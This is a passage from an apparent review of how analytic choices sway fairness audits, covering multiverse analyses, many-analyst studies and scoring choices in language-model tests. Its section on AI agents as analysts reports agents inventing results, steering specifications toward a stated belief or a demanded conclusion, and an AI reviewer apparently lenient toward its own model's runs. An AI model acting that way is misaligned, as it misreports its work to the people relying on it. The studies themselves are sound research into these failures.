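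Five of the 16 specifications find adverse impact. To see which choices matter, the auditor can score each "found" as 1 and each "not found" as 0, then divide the variance of the scores among the choices. The average score is 0.75 with all five groups, 0.25 with each of the next two groupings and 0 with the last. These differences between the groupings account for 35% of the variance, the period for 16% and the test for only 2%.

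The other 47% comes from interactions, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. The interaction between grouping and test accounts for 20%, and the one between period and test for 16%. The choice of test looks almost irrelevant by itself, but it determines whether the period matters. The impact ratios are the same with one year of data as with two, while the z-test finds nothing with only one year.

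### The specification curve

A multiverse with thousands of results needs a graph. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the options behind each one in a grid underneath. If all the low estimates use the same age cutoff, for instance, the reader can see it at once.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test the curve as a whole, asking how often chance alone would produce results this strong. In one example, researchers had applied for real jobs with fictitious résumés, randomly giving some of them distinctively Black names. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 90 specifications on the data, combining two regression models, three samples (men, women or both) and 15 definitions of résumé quality. They then shuffled the names among the résumés 500 times, which removed any real link between name and callback, and reran all 90 specifications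 after each shuffle.

In the real data, all 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for Black names. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specifications share most of their data and so tend to agree even by chance. The published p-value implies that all 90 also agreed on a direction in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. The size and significance of the gap are much stronger evidence. The median gap was 3.1 percentage points, and 85 of the 90 results were significant. For each of these two measures, less than 0.2% of the shuffled datasets produced a result as strong.

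Another example was a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 estimated an effect in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the evidence was no stronger than chance would produce.

Shuffling is simplest when researchers have assigned the names at random. When nobody assigned the attribute, as in an employer's application records, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing records.

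### One model, 28 scores

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) is the main application of this method to algorithmic fairness. It uses one of the census datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult, with the task of predicting whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. It measures fairness by race with the equalized odds difference, which ranges from 0 (no gap between groups) to 1 (the greatest possible gap).

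They began with nine decisions about building a model:

- whether to exclude race, sex or both from the inputs
- which racial groups to drop from the training data
- whether to rescale continuous variables
- how to group ages
- how to group incomes
- how to turn categories into numbers
- which of four types of model to train
- how to divide people between training and test data
- where to set the cutoff for a positive prediction

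Combining the options gave 61,440 models. All were evaluated in the same way, and their scores ranged from 0 to 1. Fairness correlated only weakly with performance (0.15 with the F1 score and 0.19 with accuracy), so a developer could often choose a model with smaller gaps without losing much performance.

Simson and colleagues then kept each model and its predictions fixed and varied only the evaluation. This part is closer to an auditor's work. They combined three decisions:

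| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to compare races | The largest gap between any two groups, or White people against everyone else |
| Which groups to evaluate | All of them, or only those kept in the model's training data |
| Which people to evaluate | Everyone, the largest region, the region with the highest share of the privileged group, Los Angeles, San Francisco, only people without military service, or only citizens |

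Evaluating each model 28 times produced 1,720,320 scores. The highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.5% of the models, and spanned the full range from 0 to 1 for 5.8%.

Simson and colleagues examined two models closely. One had a typical amount of variation and scored 0.638 under the original evaluation. The other had high variation and scored 1.000, the worst possible result. Both scored a perfect 0 under at least one of the other evaluations.

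### Which choices drove the scores

Simson and colleagues used functional analysis of variance (FANOVA) to find which model-building decisions were influential. FANOVA divides up the variance in the same way as in the 16-specification example. Nine decisions have 511 possible effects, counting every interaction.

| Decision or interaction | Share of variance in fairness scores |
|---|---|
| Dividing people between training and test data | 37.5% |
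| That division combined with the prediction cutoff | 31.3% |
| Prediction cutoff | 8.1% |
| Each of the other 508 effects | 0.8% or less |

The interaction was strong enough to reverse the ranking of the cutoffs. One cutoff, based on the most extreme 10% of scores, gave the least fair models when the researchers balanced the training and test data by insurance status, but the fairest on average when they divided the data any other way.

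An auditor can find the most important decisions by running a small random sample of the multiverse, but ranking the minor ones takes a larger sample. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis on 50 random samples, each containing 1% of the models (about 614). The estimated shares of variance had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set, but that figure mostly reflects the few large effects. The rankings of all the effects had an average correlation of only 0.53 with the full ranking, rising to 0.94 with a 20% sample.

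### How much of the spread is noise

The spread of 0.9 is the difference between the highest and lowest of 28 scores. One unusual evaluation at each end is enough to produce it, even if two sensible auditors would usually disagree by less.

Small groups make odd scores likely. The data has nine racial categories, and the smallest accounts for about 0.01% of people. Suppose a fair model has a 60% chance of identifying any insured person, whatever their group. If the test data includes only one insured person from a particular group, that group's true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, which is at least 40 percentage points from the rate for the large groups. With two such groups, there is a 48% chance that the model will identify one person and miss the other, which gives the worst possible score of 1.

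Evaluating a single region makes the groups even smaller. Exact scores of 0 or 1 are a warning sign that some groups may be too small. A model scores 1 only if its rate is 100% in one group and 0% in another, and it scores 0 only if its rate is the same in every group. Neither is likely when every group has thousands of people, unless the model makes the same prediction for everyone.

Noise could also explain why the division into training and test data mattered so much, because that division determines which few members of the smallest groups end up in the test data. Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis with five other random seeds and found nearly the same shares of variance. But this doesn't rule out noise, since the division could be influential with every seed even if a different option was fairest each time. The 61,440 models aren't independent evidence either, because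 they were tested on heavily overlapping sets of people.

*Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, used the same insurance task but kept only White people and a combined group of Black and Native American people. The racial disparity was relatively low, and the researchers had to create a separate high-disparity version for some tests. The low disparity fits the idea that very small groups produced many of the extreme scores, though comparing only two groups can also hide real gaps.

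An auditor can measure the noise directly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, divides the spread among six demographic groups by the spread that random variation alone would produce. It counts a disparity only if the whole confidence interval for that ratio is above one. The same check on the 28 evaluations would show how much of the 0.9 remains after accounting for noise.

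### What the result means for real audits

The second step of the procedure would remove some of the 28 evaluations. Simson and colleagues "strongly" discourage dropping groups and call evaluation on part of the population undesirable, though sometimes necessary. Without those options, only two evaluations remain: the largest gap between any two groups, and the gap between White people and everyone else. The 94.5% figure doesn't show how much those two usually differ.

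The discouraged options are still worth including because people use them. Most of the COMPAS publications in the previous section kept only two racial groups, and the COMPAS data itself comes from one county. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that a multiverse meant to criticize a practice can include anything analysts might plausibly do, while one meant to answer a question should include only analyses that are justified and address that question. The 28 evaluations work well as criticism because they show how much room someone has to make an unfair model look fair without changing the model or even the fairness measure. They are not evidence of how much careful auditors would disagree.

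New York's rule fixes the racial categories, which removes some of the auditor's discretion. But its 2% provision and the wide choice of period and place still let auditors decide which groups and which people to evaluate, two of the three decisions in the experiment. The impact ratio also resembles the largest-gap score in that a very small group can set the standard for all the others.

The least demanding version of the method is practical for most auditors, who can keep the tool's recommendations fixed and recalculate the results under each defensible evaluation without retraining anything.

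### Fairness multiverses since 2024

Later work has extended the idea, mostly in research settings. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Broden and colleagues combined a multiverse with conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. They examined how often the sets contained the right answer for each group. Audit results can also vary because retraining produces a different model or because the people in the records change. *Same Model, Different People* separates both from the variation in a multiverse, which reruns the analysis of one tool on one set of records and so covers neither.

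*AgentFairBench* shows how much a single statistical choice can matter. Its researchers had planned to correct for multiple tests across every combination they tested, then realized this would count some of the same data twice. They changed the plan and published the alternatives, so readers can see how the change affected the result. Four combinations showed a disparity under the revised method, six under the original plan and three under a stricter correction.

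*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) varied the format in which language models made decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. Across the five models, no demographic difference remained statistically significant after correction in any format, and a candidate's position in the list had the largest effect. The paper recommends using several formats and planting a known bias to confirm that the audit can detect one.

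Nobody appears to have published a full multiverse analysis of a deployed hiring system. The Barcelona audit, *Applied and Filtered*, comes closest. It analyzed the employment agency's records separately by decision stage, demographic group, sector and year, but did not cover every combination of choices. It found that overall parity could coexist with substantial disparities at particular stages. Full multiverse analyses may soon take less labor, since AI agents can now build them, as in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026).

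### Who decides what is defensible

The main objection is that poor analyses can outnumber good ones. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) illustrates this with five decisions, each with two options. If one option is better every time but the analyst treats both as equally good, only one of the 32 combinations, or 3%, is fully justified. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4%. The average result then reveals very little about the effect of interest.

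Del Giudice and Gangestad's real example is a study of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. Its multiverse contained more than 15,000 measures of well-being, each made from a small selection of questionnaire items. They estimate that one full questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no random error, while measures made from one to four of its items had reliabilities of only 0.14 to 0.39. Unreliable measures weaken any association, so including thousands of them makes the estimated effect more likely to be small.

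They suggest sorting decisions into three types. Applied to a hiring audit, the types look like this:

| Type of decision | Example | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The options are equivalent | Which of two identical duplicate applications to delete | Include both, or just pick one |
| One option is better, or the options answer different questions | Dropping unknowns or counting them all as White; analyzing job A or job B | Use the better option, or run separate multiverses |
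| Nobody knows whether the options are equivalent | Weighting or surname regression for inferred race | Include both and treat the results as exploratory |

Someone still has to assign each decision to a type, and experts disagree. Rohrer and colleagues describe a reanalysis of the data on teenagers. The original researchers had concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. A second team made different choices, built its own specification curve, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

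Simonsohn and colleagues accept that no method can remove this judgment, but they reply that a published multiverse shows why two parties disagree. If a vendor and its critics each run the specifications they consider defensible and get similar distributions of results, they originally disagreed because of the few results each had chosen to report. If the distributions differ, they disagree about which analyses are valid, and more calculations won't settle that.

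Researchers who disagree about data choices sometimes don't need to settle the disagreement. Critics of the hurricane study argued over which storms and control variables to include. Simonsohn and colleagues kept the original study's storms and its treatment of damage, and found that changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the result nonsignificant.

### Whether every combination deserves equal weight

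In the 16-specification example, 31% of the specifications show adverse impact. This percentage depends on which specifications the auditor listed, so it is not the probability that the tool has an adverse impact.

| Specifications included | Number finding adverse impact | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Without the comparison of Black applicants with everyone else | 5 of 12 | 42% |
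| Also without the one-year period | 4 of 6 | 67% |

Both exclusions are reasonable, because comparing Black applicants with everyone else hides part of the gap with White applicants, and discarding half the data weakens the z-test if nothing changed between the years. But together, the exclusions turn a minority of findings into a majority, even though the records are the same. Adding near-duplicates of one specification would also change the percentage.

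Rohrer and colleagues discuss a stricter reading, in which any result from a justified specification is considered possible, even if it appears only once. This avoids treating counts as probabilities, but it gives the most unusual justified specification as much influence as all the others together. They call this reading "typically unattractive" even when every specification is justified.

An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the results for each choice separately instead of as a single percentage. For the invented tool, the auditor could report that the four-fifths rule finds adverse impact only when the group of 20 is included, and that the z-test finds anything only when both years of data are used. A reader who rejects one of the options can then ignore its results. If the audit has to end in a single verdict, the auditor should also name a main set of choices in advance.

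### Dismissing a real disparity

A vendor could use a large multiverse to hide an unwelcome result. Suppose it runs 100 specifications of the invented audit, 96 of which pool the two jobs. It could then report that only 4% produced a ratio as low as 0.43, which would make the result for job B look like a fluke.

Job B is best treated as a separate question, for which the auditor can use one year of data or two, and either test. The ratio is 0.43 in each period, and z is 4.99 with both years and 3.53 with one, so all four specifications show adverse impact. For job A, none of the four do. Running a smaller multiverse for each job gives a clear answer for each, whereas the large multiverse mixed the two together.

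Rohrer and colleagues report the same problem in political science. A very large multiverse appeared to show that results varied widely, but a reanalysis found that much of the variation came from models that were unjustified once the research question was clear.

The résumé experiment shows that a multiverse can also strengthen a finding of discrimination, since skeptics could not attribute the callback gap to a convenient choice of model or sample. The 90 specifications were less varied than they might appear, though, because using 15 definitions of résumé quality makes little difference to a simple gap between randomly assigned names. The experiment's other conclusion, that better résumés helped applicants with Black names less, was less robust, as only 13 of its 90 results were significant.

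A real disparity in a small group may still not be statistically significant when the audit is repeated under different choices. The invented tool's gap for the group of 20 is nonsignificant whether the auditor uses one year of data or two, so the audit neither establishes nor rules out a real disparity.

### When every specification is wrong

A multiverse analysis varies only the choices the analyst has thought of, so its specifications can all share a flaw, and their agreement can then create false confidence. Before Barenstein found ProPublica's faulty cutoff, an analyst could have run thousands of specifications on the COMPAS file, and every one that used the two-year recidivism rate would have overstated that rate.

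The records of a real tool can't show which specification is right either, because nobody knows how fair the tool really is. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulation. The study created artificial cities, made the decision system fair in some and unfair in others, and counted how often an audit reached the right verdict without that information. Most conditions used 500 cities.

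An auditor of a hiring tool could do the same with simulated applicants who resemble the real ones. If a specification misses a large planted disparity most of the time, or often finds one where none exists, the auditor has a reason to exclude it before analyzing the real records.

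## How far analysts differ when given the same data

In a many-analyst study, analysts answer the same question from the same dataset, and each decides independently how to clean the data, what to compare and which test to run. This can reveal choices that the designer of a multiverse analysis missed.

### Referees and skin tone

The best-known study of this kind resembles a bias audit, but of soccer referees rather than a hiring tool. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 men in the top leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Skin tone was unknown for the 467 players without a photograph, who were mostly new or recently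 promoted.

Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players got significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The estimated odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times the odds for those with the lightest, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. The teams' expertise, prior beliefs and ratings from other analysts did not explain why their estimates differed.

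### Immigration and social policy

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team that finished became a coauthor whatever it found, so no team needed a striking result to get published.

The teams produced 1,253 statistical models with usable results. Slightly more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter showed a significant negative effect, and 16.9% showed a significant positive one. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12.

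Breznau and colleagues tried to trace the differences to 107 choices, each made by at least three teams. Those choices explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. Adding the researchers' expertise and beliefs still left 95.2% unexplained.

That figure doesn't mean the teams chose at random. Another 59 choices were too rare to include, and there were too few teams to test more than a handful of interactions at once. In the 16-specification example from the previous section, interactions accounted for 47% of the variance, even though every result followed exactly from three known choices.

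### Nonstandard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) use the title term for the variation between researchers who analyze the same sample. They had 164 teams test six hypotheses about financial markets. The working paper described the nonstandard errors as about as large as the standard errors. Peer feedback reduced the nonstandard errors, and participants underestimated their size.

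To compare the two, suppose five auditors of the invented hiring tool each report how much less often it recommends Black applicants, using choices from earlier sections.

| Auditor's choice | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Use only the second year, after the vendor replaced the model | 2.0 |
| Compare Black applicants with everyone else | 6.1 |
| Compare Black applicants with White applicants | 8.0 |
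| Count people who gave up during the assessment as rejected | 11.6 |
| Adjust for the different jobs that Black and White applicants applied for | 22.0 |

The middle half of these estimates runs from 6.1 to 11.6, a range of 5.5 points. If five auditors had instead made the same choices, each with a new sample of 800 White and 300 Black applicants, the middle half of their estimates would typically span about 3.3 points. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling, so an auditor who publishes one may be leaving out the larger uncertainty from the auditor's own choices.

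### Disagreement over the question

The five auditors did not all answer the same question. The first measured the current model, the second used a different comparison group, and the fifth estimated what would happen if Black and White applicants had applied for the same jobs. Critics make a similar objection to the many-analyst studies.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the immigration study tested several hypotheses. The study offered two main measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies on subjects from pensions to housing, and immigration could plausibly reduce support for one policy but not another. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

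Both points apply to audits. When a client asks whether a tool is biased, the question is about as vague as the one about immigration, and auditors will differ partly because they interpret it differently. New York's rule is much more specific because it fixes the groups and the formula.

The soccer question was also ambiguous, because it could be about the raw difference in red cards or the difference between players alike in position, age and other relevant respects. Some teams instead looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and some deliberately tried unusual methods to add variety. Two teams produced estimates near 2.9, far above most of the others.

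A later reanalysis of the soccer data tested only the second meaning, discrimination between otherwise similar players, and ran 486 regressions. The odds ratios were all above 1, with a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. The clearer question removed most of the spread in the estimates, but the share of significant results barely changed, at 68% of the regressions compared with 69% of the 29 teams. When an estimate is close to the threshold for significance, small differences in method are enough to lead analysts to different conclusions.

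In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, the critics Auspurg and Brüderl (2024) still see a large crowd of analysts as a more systematic way to investigate uncertainty than individual replications, and they recommend ways to make better use of it.

### Fixing the quantity and the data

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) examines whether analysts still disagree when they are told exactly what to estimate. In the study, 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy three times, first with few constraints, then with a shared research design, and finally with both that design and data the organizers had cleaned.

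The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round and 4.0 in the second, so the shared design did not bring the teams closer together, partly because some teams didn't follow it correctly. In the third round, with the cleaned data, the range fell to 2.4 points. This is the most useful result from the human studies for an auditor, because it suggests that a rule like New York's, which fixes the formula but leaves much of the data preparation open, may still allow a lot of disagreement.

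### Whether these are worst cases

Organizers may also have picked questions that analysts were likely to disagree on. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) addressed this by drawing a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified by type. At least five analysts independently retested one claim from each study, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

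The results were less alarming than those of the immigration study. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original researchers. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and only 2% found the opposite effect. But all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion on just 34 of the 100 claims.

The reanalyses differed more in the size of the effect than in the conclusion. Only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original estimate. This matters for an audit because a cutoff such as the four-fifths rule depends on the size of the gap as well as its direction. Agreement was also lower for observational studies than for experiments, and an audit of an employer's records is observational.

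Poor analysts don't seem to be the main reason results differ. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher were no closer to the original results. Reanalyses that peers rated as high quality reached the original conclusion slightly less often than those rated as medium quality, though this may be chance.

### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies with human researchers take a lot of work. The one on financial markets took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years in total. AI agents can now write and run the analyses, so researchers can repeat such a study thousands of times and change one condition at a time.

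In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, and a US election survey. They specified the quantity to estimate for each dataset. A separate AI reviewer read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity, which left 3,303. The remaining estimates from the election survey still ranged from negative to positive.

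Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Some agents got neutral instructions, while others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. Two more groups were told to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and one of these was also told that the user didn't care how. The share of agents who declared the hypothesis supported was higher in this last group than among agents told it was probably false, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming experiment.

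Most of that change came from the explicit demand, since results differed only modestly between agents told just that the hypothesis was true and those told just that it was false. The AI reviewer rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under the two sets of instructions that made explicit demands, compared with 21% to 23% under the others. Rejecting these runs reduced the effect of the instructions but didn't remove it. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected its own model's runs least often. Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, or the reviewer may have been lenient toward work like its own.

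### When a belief is enough

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can have a large effect even when agents are told to be rigorous. They gave agents opposing views on four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They told every agent to use its best statistical judgment. Each agent tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

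On immigration, the estimates of agents with opposing views differed by an average of 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes. A gap also appeared when the researchers fixed the quantity to be estimated in advance.

How the gap developed helps reconcile the two experiments. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they saw results and decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which specification to report. One agent took a negative association between immigration and welfare support as evidence for its view. Another, with the opposite view, saw almost the same result, attributed it to differences between countries, and changed the model to adjust for them.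 Bertran and colleagues didn't require agents to try 100 specifications, which may be why belief alone mattered less in their experiment.

Reviewers usually missed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Three human reviewers with doctoral-level training were assigned to each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed the report in 78% of cases. They saw a summary of the chosen analysis, as a journal reader would, but not the 99 specifications that the agent had tried and left out.

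### Peer review among agents

*When AI Analysts Disagree* repeated the financial-markets study with 150 AI agents, using ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents disagreed most about whether trading volume had risen. Those who measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares typically found a decline of 4.6%. The question didn't specify which measure to use, and that choice explained 95% of the variance in the volume estimates.

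Written reviews from other agents barely reduced the spread, unlike the peer feedback in the human study. After reading the reviews, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but they were about as likely to move away from the typical answer as toward it.

The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, and the spread fell sharply among those that settled on the same measure. They seemed to be copying. 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. An employer who asks several AI auditors to confer until they agree could therefore get a consensus no better than their first answers.

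Agreement among agents can also reflect the model they run on. In a separate test, 34 of 35 OpenAI agents measured volume by counting shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who used only the OpenAI agents would have seen little disagreement about how to measure volume. Although 58% of the human teams measured relative changes from one period to the next, none of the 150 Claude agents did, perhaps because of how the instructions described the task.

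### Ten published papers under 1,755 specifications

Many separate agents mostly made the same choices, so *When AI Analysts Disagree* then used a more systematic method. One agent listed the possible choices for a published paper, and a second rejected invalid ones before anyone had seen a result. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The researchers applied this method to ten papers from a management journal, which cost $28 to $96 per paper.

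The agents reproduced all ten original results. Across the 1,755 alternative specifications, the effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. For one paper, 95% of the specifications found an effect in the published direction, but only 3% found one that was also significant. The policy in that study applied to whole regions, but the original test treated smaller units within a region as independent. An auditor who counts repeat applications from the same person as separate people makes the same kind of mistake. Five of the ten papers also gave a specific assurance that their own data contradicted, such as that some choice did not affect the results.

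These percentages have limitations. The ten papers weren't a random sample, because the researchers had picked five of them for other reasons. In one paper, 47% of the specifications supported the published result, but nearly all of those also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. When a model from another company repeated the procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On one of the other four, it left out a control that the first model had always included, and the share of supporting specifications rose from 10% to 46%.

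### Audits by AI agents

The main change for an auditor is the price. Each analysis by Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. An honest auditor could have 100 agents analyze an employer's raw records for $168 and report the full range of results.

A vendor could use the same agents to find a favorable result. Suppose only 5% of defensible analyses would clear its tool. If each agent chose its analysis independently, 60 runs would cost about $100 and have a 95% chance of producing at least one analysis that cleared the tool. The vendor would not need to ask for anything improper, and a reviewer who saw only the chosen report would probably pass it.

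Miao and colleagues propose a measure to expose this, the m-value, which is the probability that an analysis chosen at random from the plausible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If a vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.95 and only two of 100 agents find a ratio that high, the m-value is 0.02. In the immigration study with human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the researchers had picked their analyses at random from the agents' range.

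A low m-value is a reason to ask how the auditor chose the analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. If every agent had missed the faulty cutoff in the COMPAS data, for example, Barenstein's corrected recidivism rate would have had a very low m-value.

An auditor with hundreds of agent-written analyses also needs to know where they differ. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that extracts each decision from the agents' code, gives equivalent decisions the same label, and groups the alternatives. Because the system reads the code as well as the report, it can find choices that an agent made but never mentioned. It doesn't show reviewers how each option changes the result, so they have to judge the options on their merits.

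### Limits of the comparison with audits

None of these studies had analysts audit an AI system. They mostly concern social science and finance, where researchers fit regressions with many possible control variables. An impact ratio, by contrast, is calculated from only four counts. If the law fixes the groups and the formula, auditors who start from the same cleaned table should get the same ratio, and most of the disagreement seen in the immigration study could not arise.

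Other differences between these studies and real audits could make audit results vary more. The teams in the studies received a dataset someone else had assembled, while an auditor may also help choose which period, jobs and employers to include. An auditor's client also often stands to gain from a particular answer, which the immigration researchers did not.

The 116 New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected can't show how much auditors would differ on the same data, because most cover different tools and applicants. Researchers could test this directly by giving 20 auditing firms the same raw export from a recruitment system and asking each for the ratios that New York requires. Giving another 20 firms a cleaned version of the export would show how much of the disagreement comes from preparing the data.

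## Cleaning and scoring choices in tests of language models

Evaluators of language models face much the same choices as an auditor of a hiring tool, but their records are a model's answers or an AI agent's attempts at a task. They must decide which test questions to keep, what to do when there is no usable answer, and what counts as a success.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may decline to answer, reach its output limit before finishing, or write something that the scoring software can't read. The evaluator can drop these cases or find some way to count them, as with applicants who skipped the question about race.

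*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, shows how much the scoring method matters. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions acceptably. Llama was wrong on 30.0% and declined the rest, about 31%. Gemma was wrong on 58.7% and declined less than 3%. The table shows three scores for each model, calculated from these figures.

| Treatment of declined questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
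|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Drop them | 56.4% | 39.8% |
| Neutral (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one) | 8.8 | −19.9 |

Counting declined questions as failures produces a tie and rewards guessing, while dropping them favors a model that declines the questions that are hard for it. One model in the same test, GPT-oss-20B, declined 55.9% of the questions, so dropping them would base its score on fewer than half of the questions.

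Evaluators usually count unfinished and unreadable answers in one of the other categories. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model tested on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gets zero for a wrong answer and also for submitting nothing before it reaches the limit of a million tokens (word fragments). Readers therefore can't tell from the score whether a model answered wrongly or ran out of tokens. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions, instead reports unreadable answers in a separate column.

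### "Unknown" answers in bias questions

In some tests, declining to choose is the right answer. BBQ, a widely used set of questions for detecting stereotypes, includes short texts that leave out the fact the question asks for. A text might mention an older man and a younger man, then ask which of them had trouble with his phone. The model can name either man or choose an option such as "can't be determined", which is correct. For these questions, the bias score is

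bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1]

A score of 0 means the answers lean neither way, and a positive score means they lean toward the stereotype. Suppose a model is asked 100 such questions. It chooses "unknown" 60 times, the stereotyped person 16 times and the other person 4 times. The remaining 20 responses are refusals or unreadable.

| Treatment of the 20 responses | Accuracy | Bias score |
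|---|---|---|
| Count them as "unknown" | 80% | 0.12 |
| Drop them | 75% | 0.15 |
| Count them as wrong, but not as naming a person | 60% | 0.24 |
| Count them as wrong and as naming a person | 60% | −0.08 |

The treatment in the last row is a mistake, but an easy one to make, since a script may count everything except the "unknown" option as a named person. This mistake makes the model appear to lean against the stereotype. The other three treatments are defensible, yet the highest of their scores is twice the lowest. An evaluator might also reasonably treat refusals and garbled responses differently, because a refusal such as "I can't assume that about either man" means much the same as "unknown", while a garbled response doesn't.

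A model that always answers "unknown" gets a perfect score of 0 on these questions. BBQ therefore also has versions in which the text does give the answer and "unknown" is wrong.

### The denominator of a hallucination rate

A hallucination, in this context, is a confident wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" that many readers probably take for the share of answers that are wrong. In fact, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it, the rate is

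hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The formula leaves out right answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%, although it is wrong on only 24% of the questions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* uses the same name for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, which here would be 24%. *KG-Guard* (2026) calculates its rate only among the questions that a system answered, which here would be 24/84, or 29%.

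The choice can change how two real models compare. The first row of the table gives the rates that Jackson and colleagues published. The other two rows follow from those rates and each model's accuracy, which was 39% for GPT-5 at high effort and 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The last row leaves out partly correct answers.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
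| Questions the model didn't get right | 81% | 26% |
| All questions | 49% | 22% |
| Answers that were fully right or wrong | 56% | 58% |

An answer from GPT-5 was about as likely to be wrong as an answer from Haiku, even though GPT-5's published rate is three times as high. Haiku's rate is low because it declined many questions, and it declined many because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

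None of the three denominators is wrong. Artificial Analysis's version shows what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will be misled. In Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model is wrong on about 12% of questions. Its hallucination rate must therefore be near 12/21, or 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

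A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that no model came close to declining everything. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

### Faulty questions

Some test questions have a wrong answer key or can't be answered as written. When Epoch AI, a research group, first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

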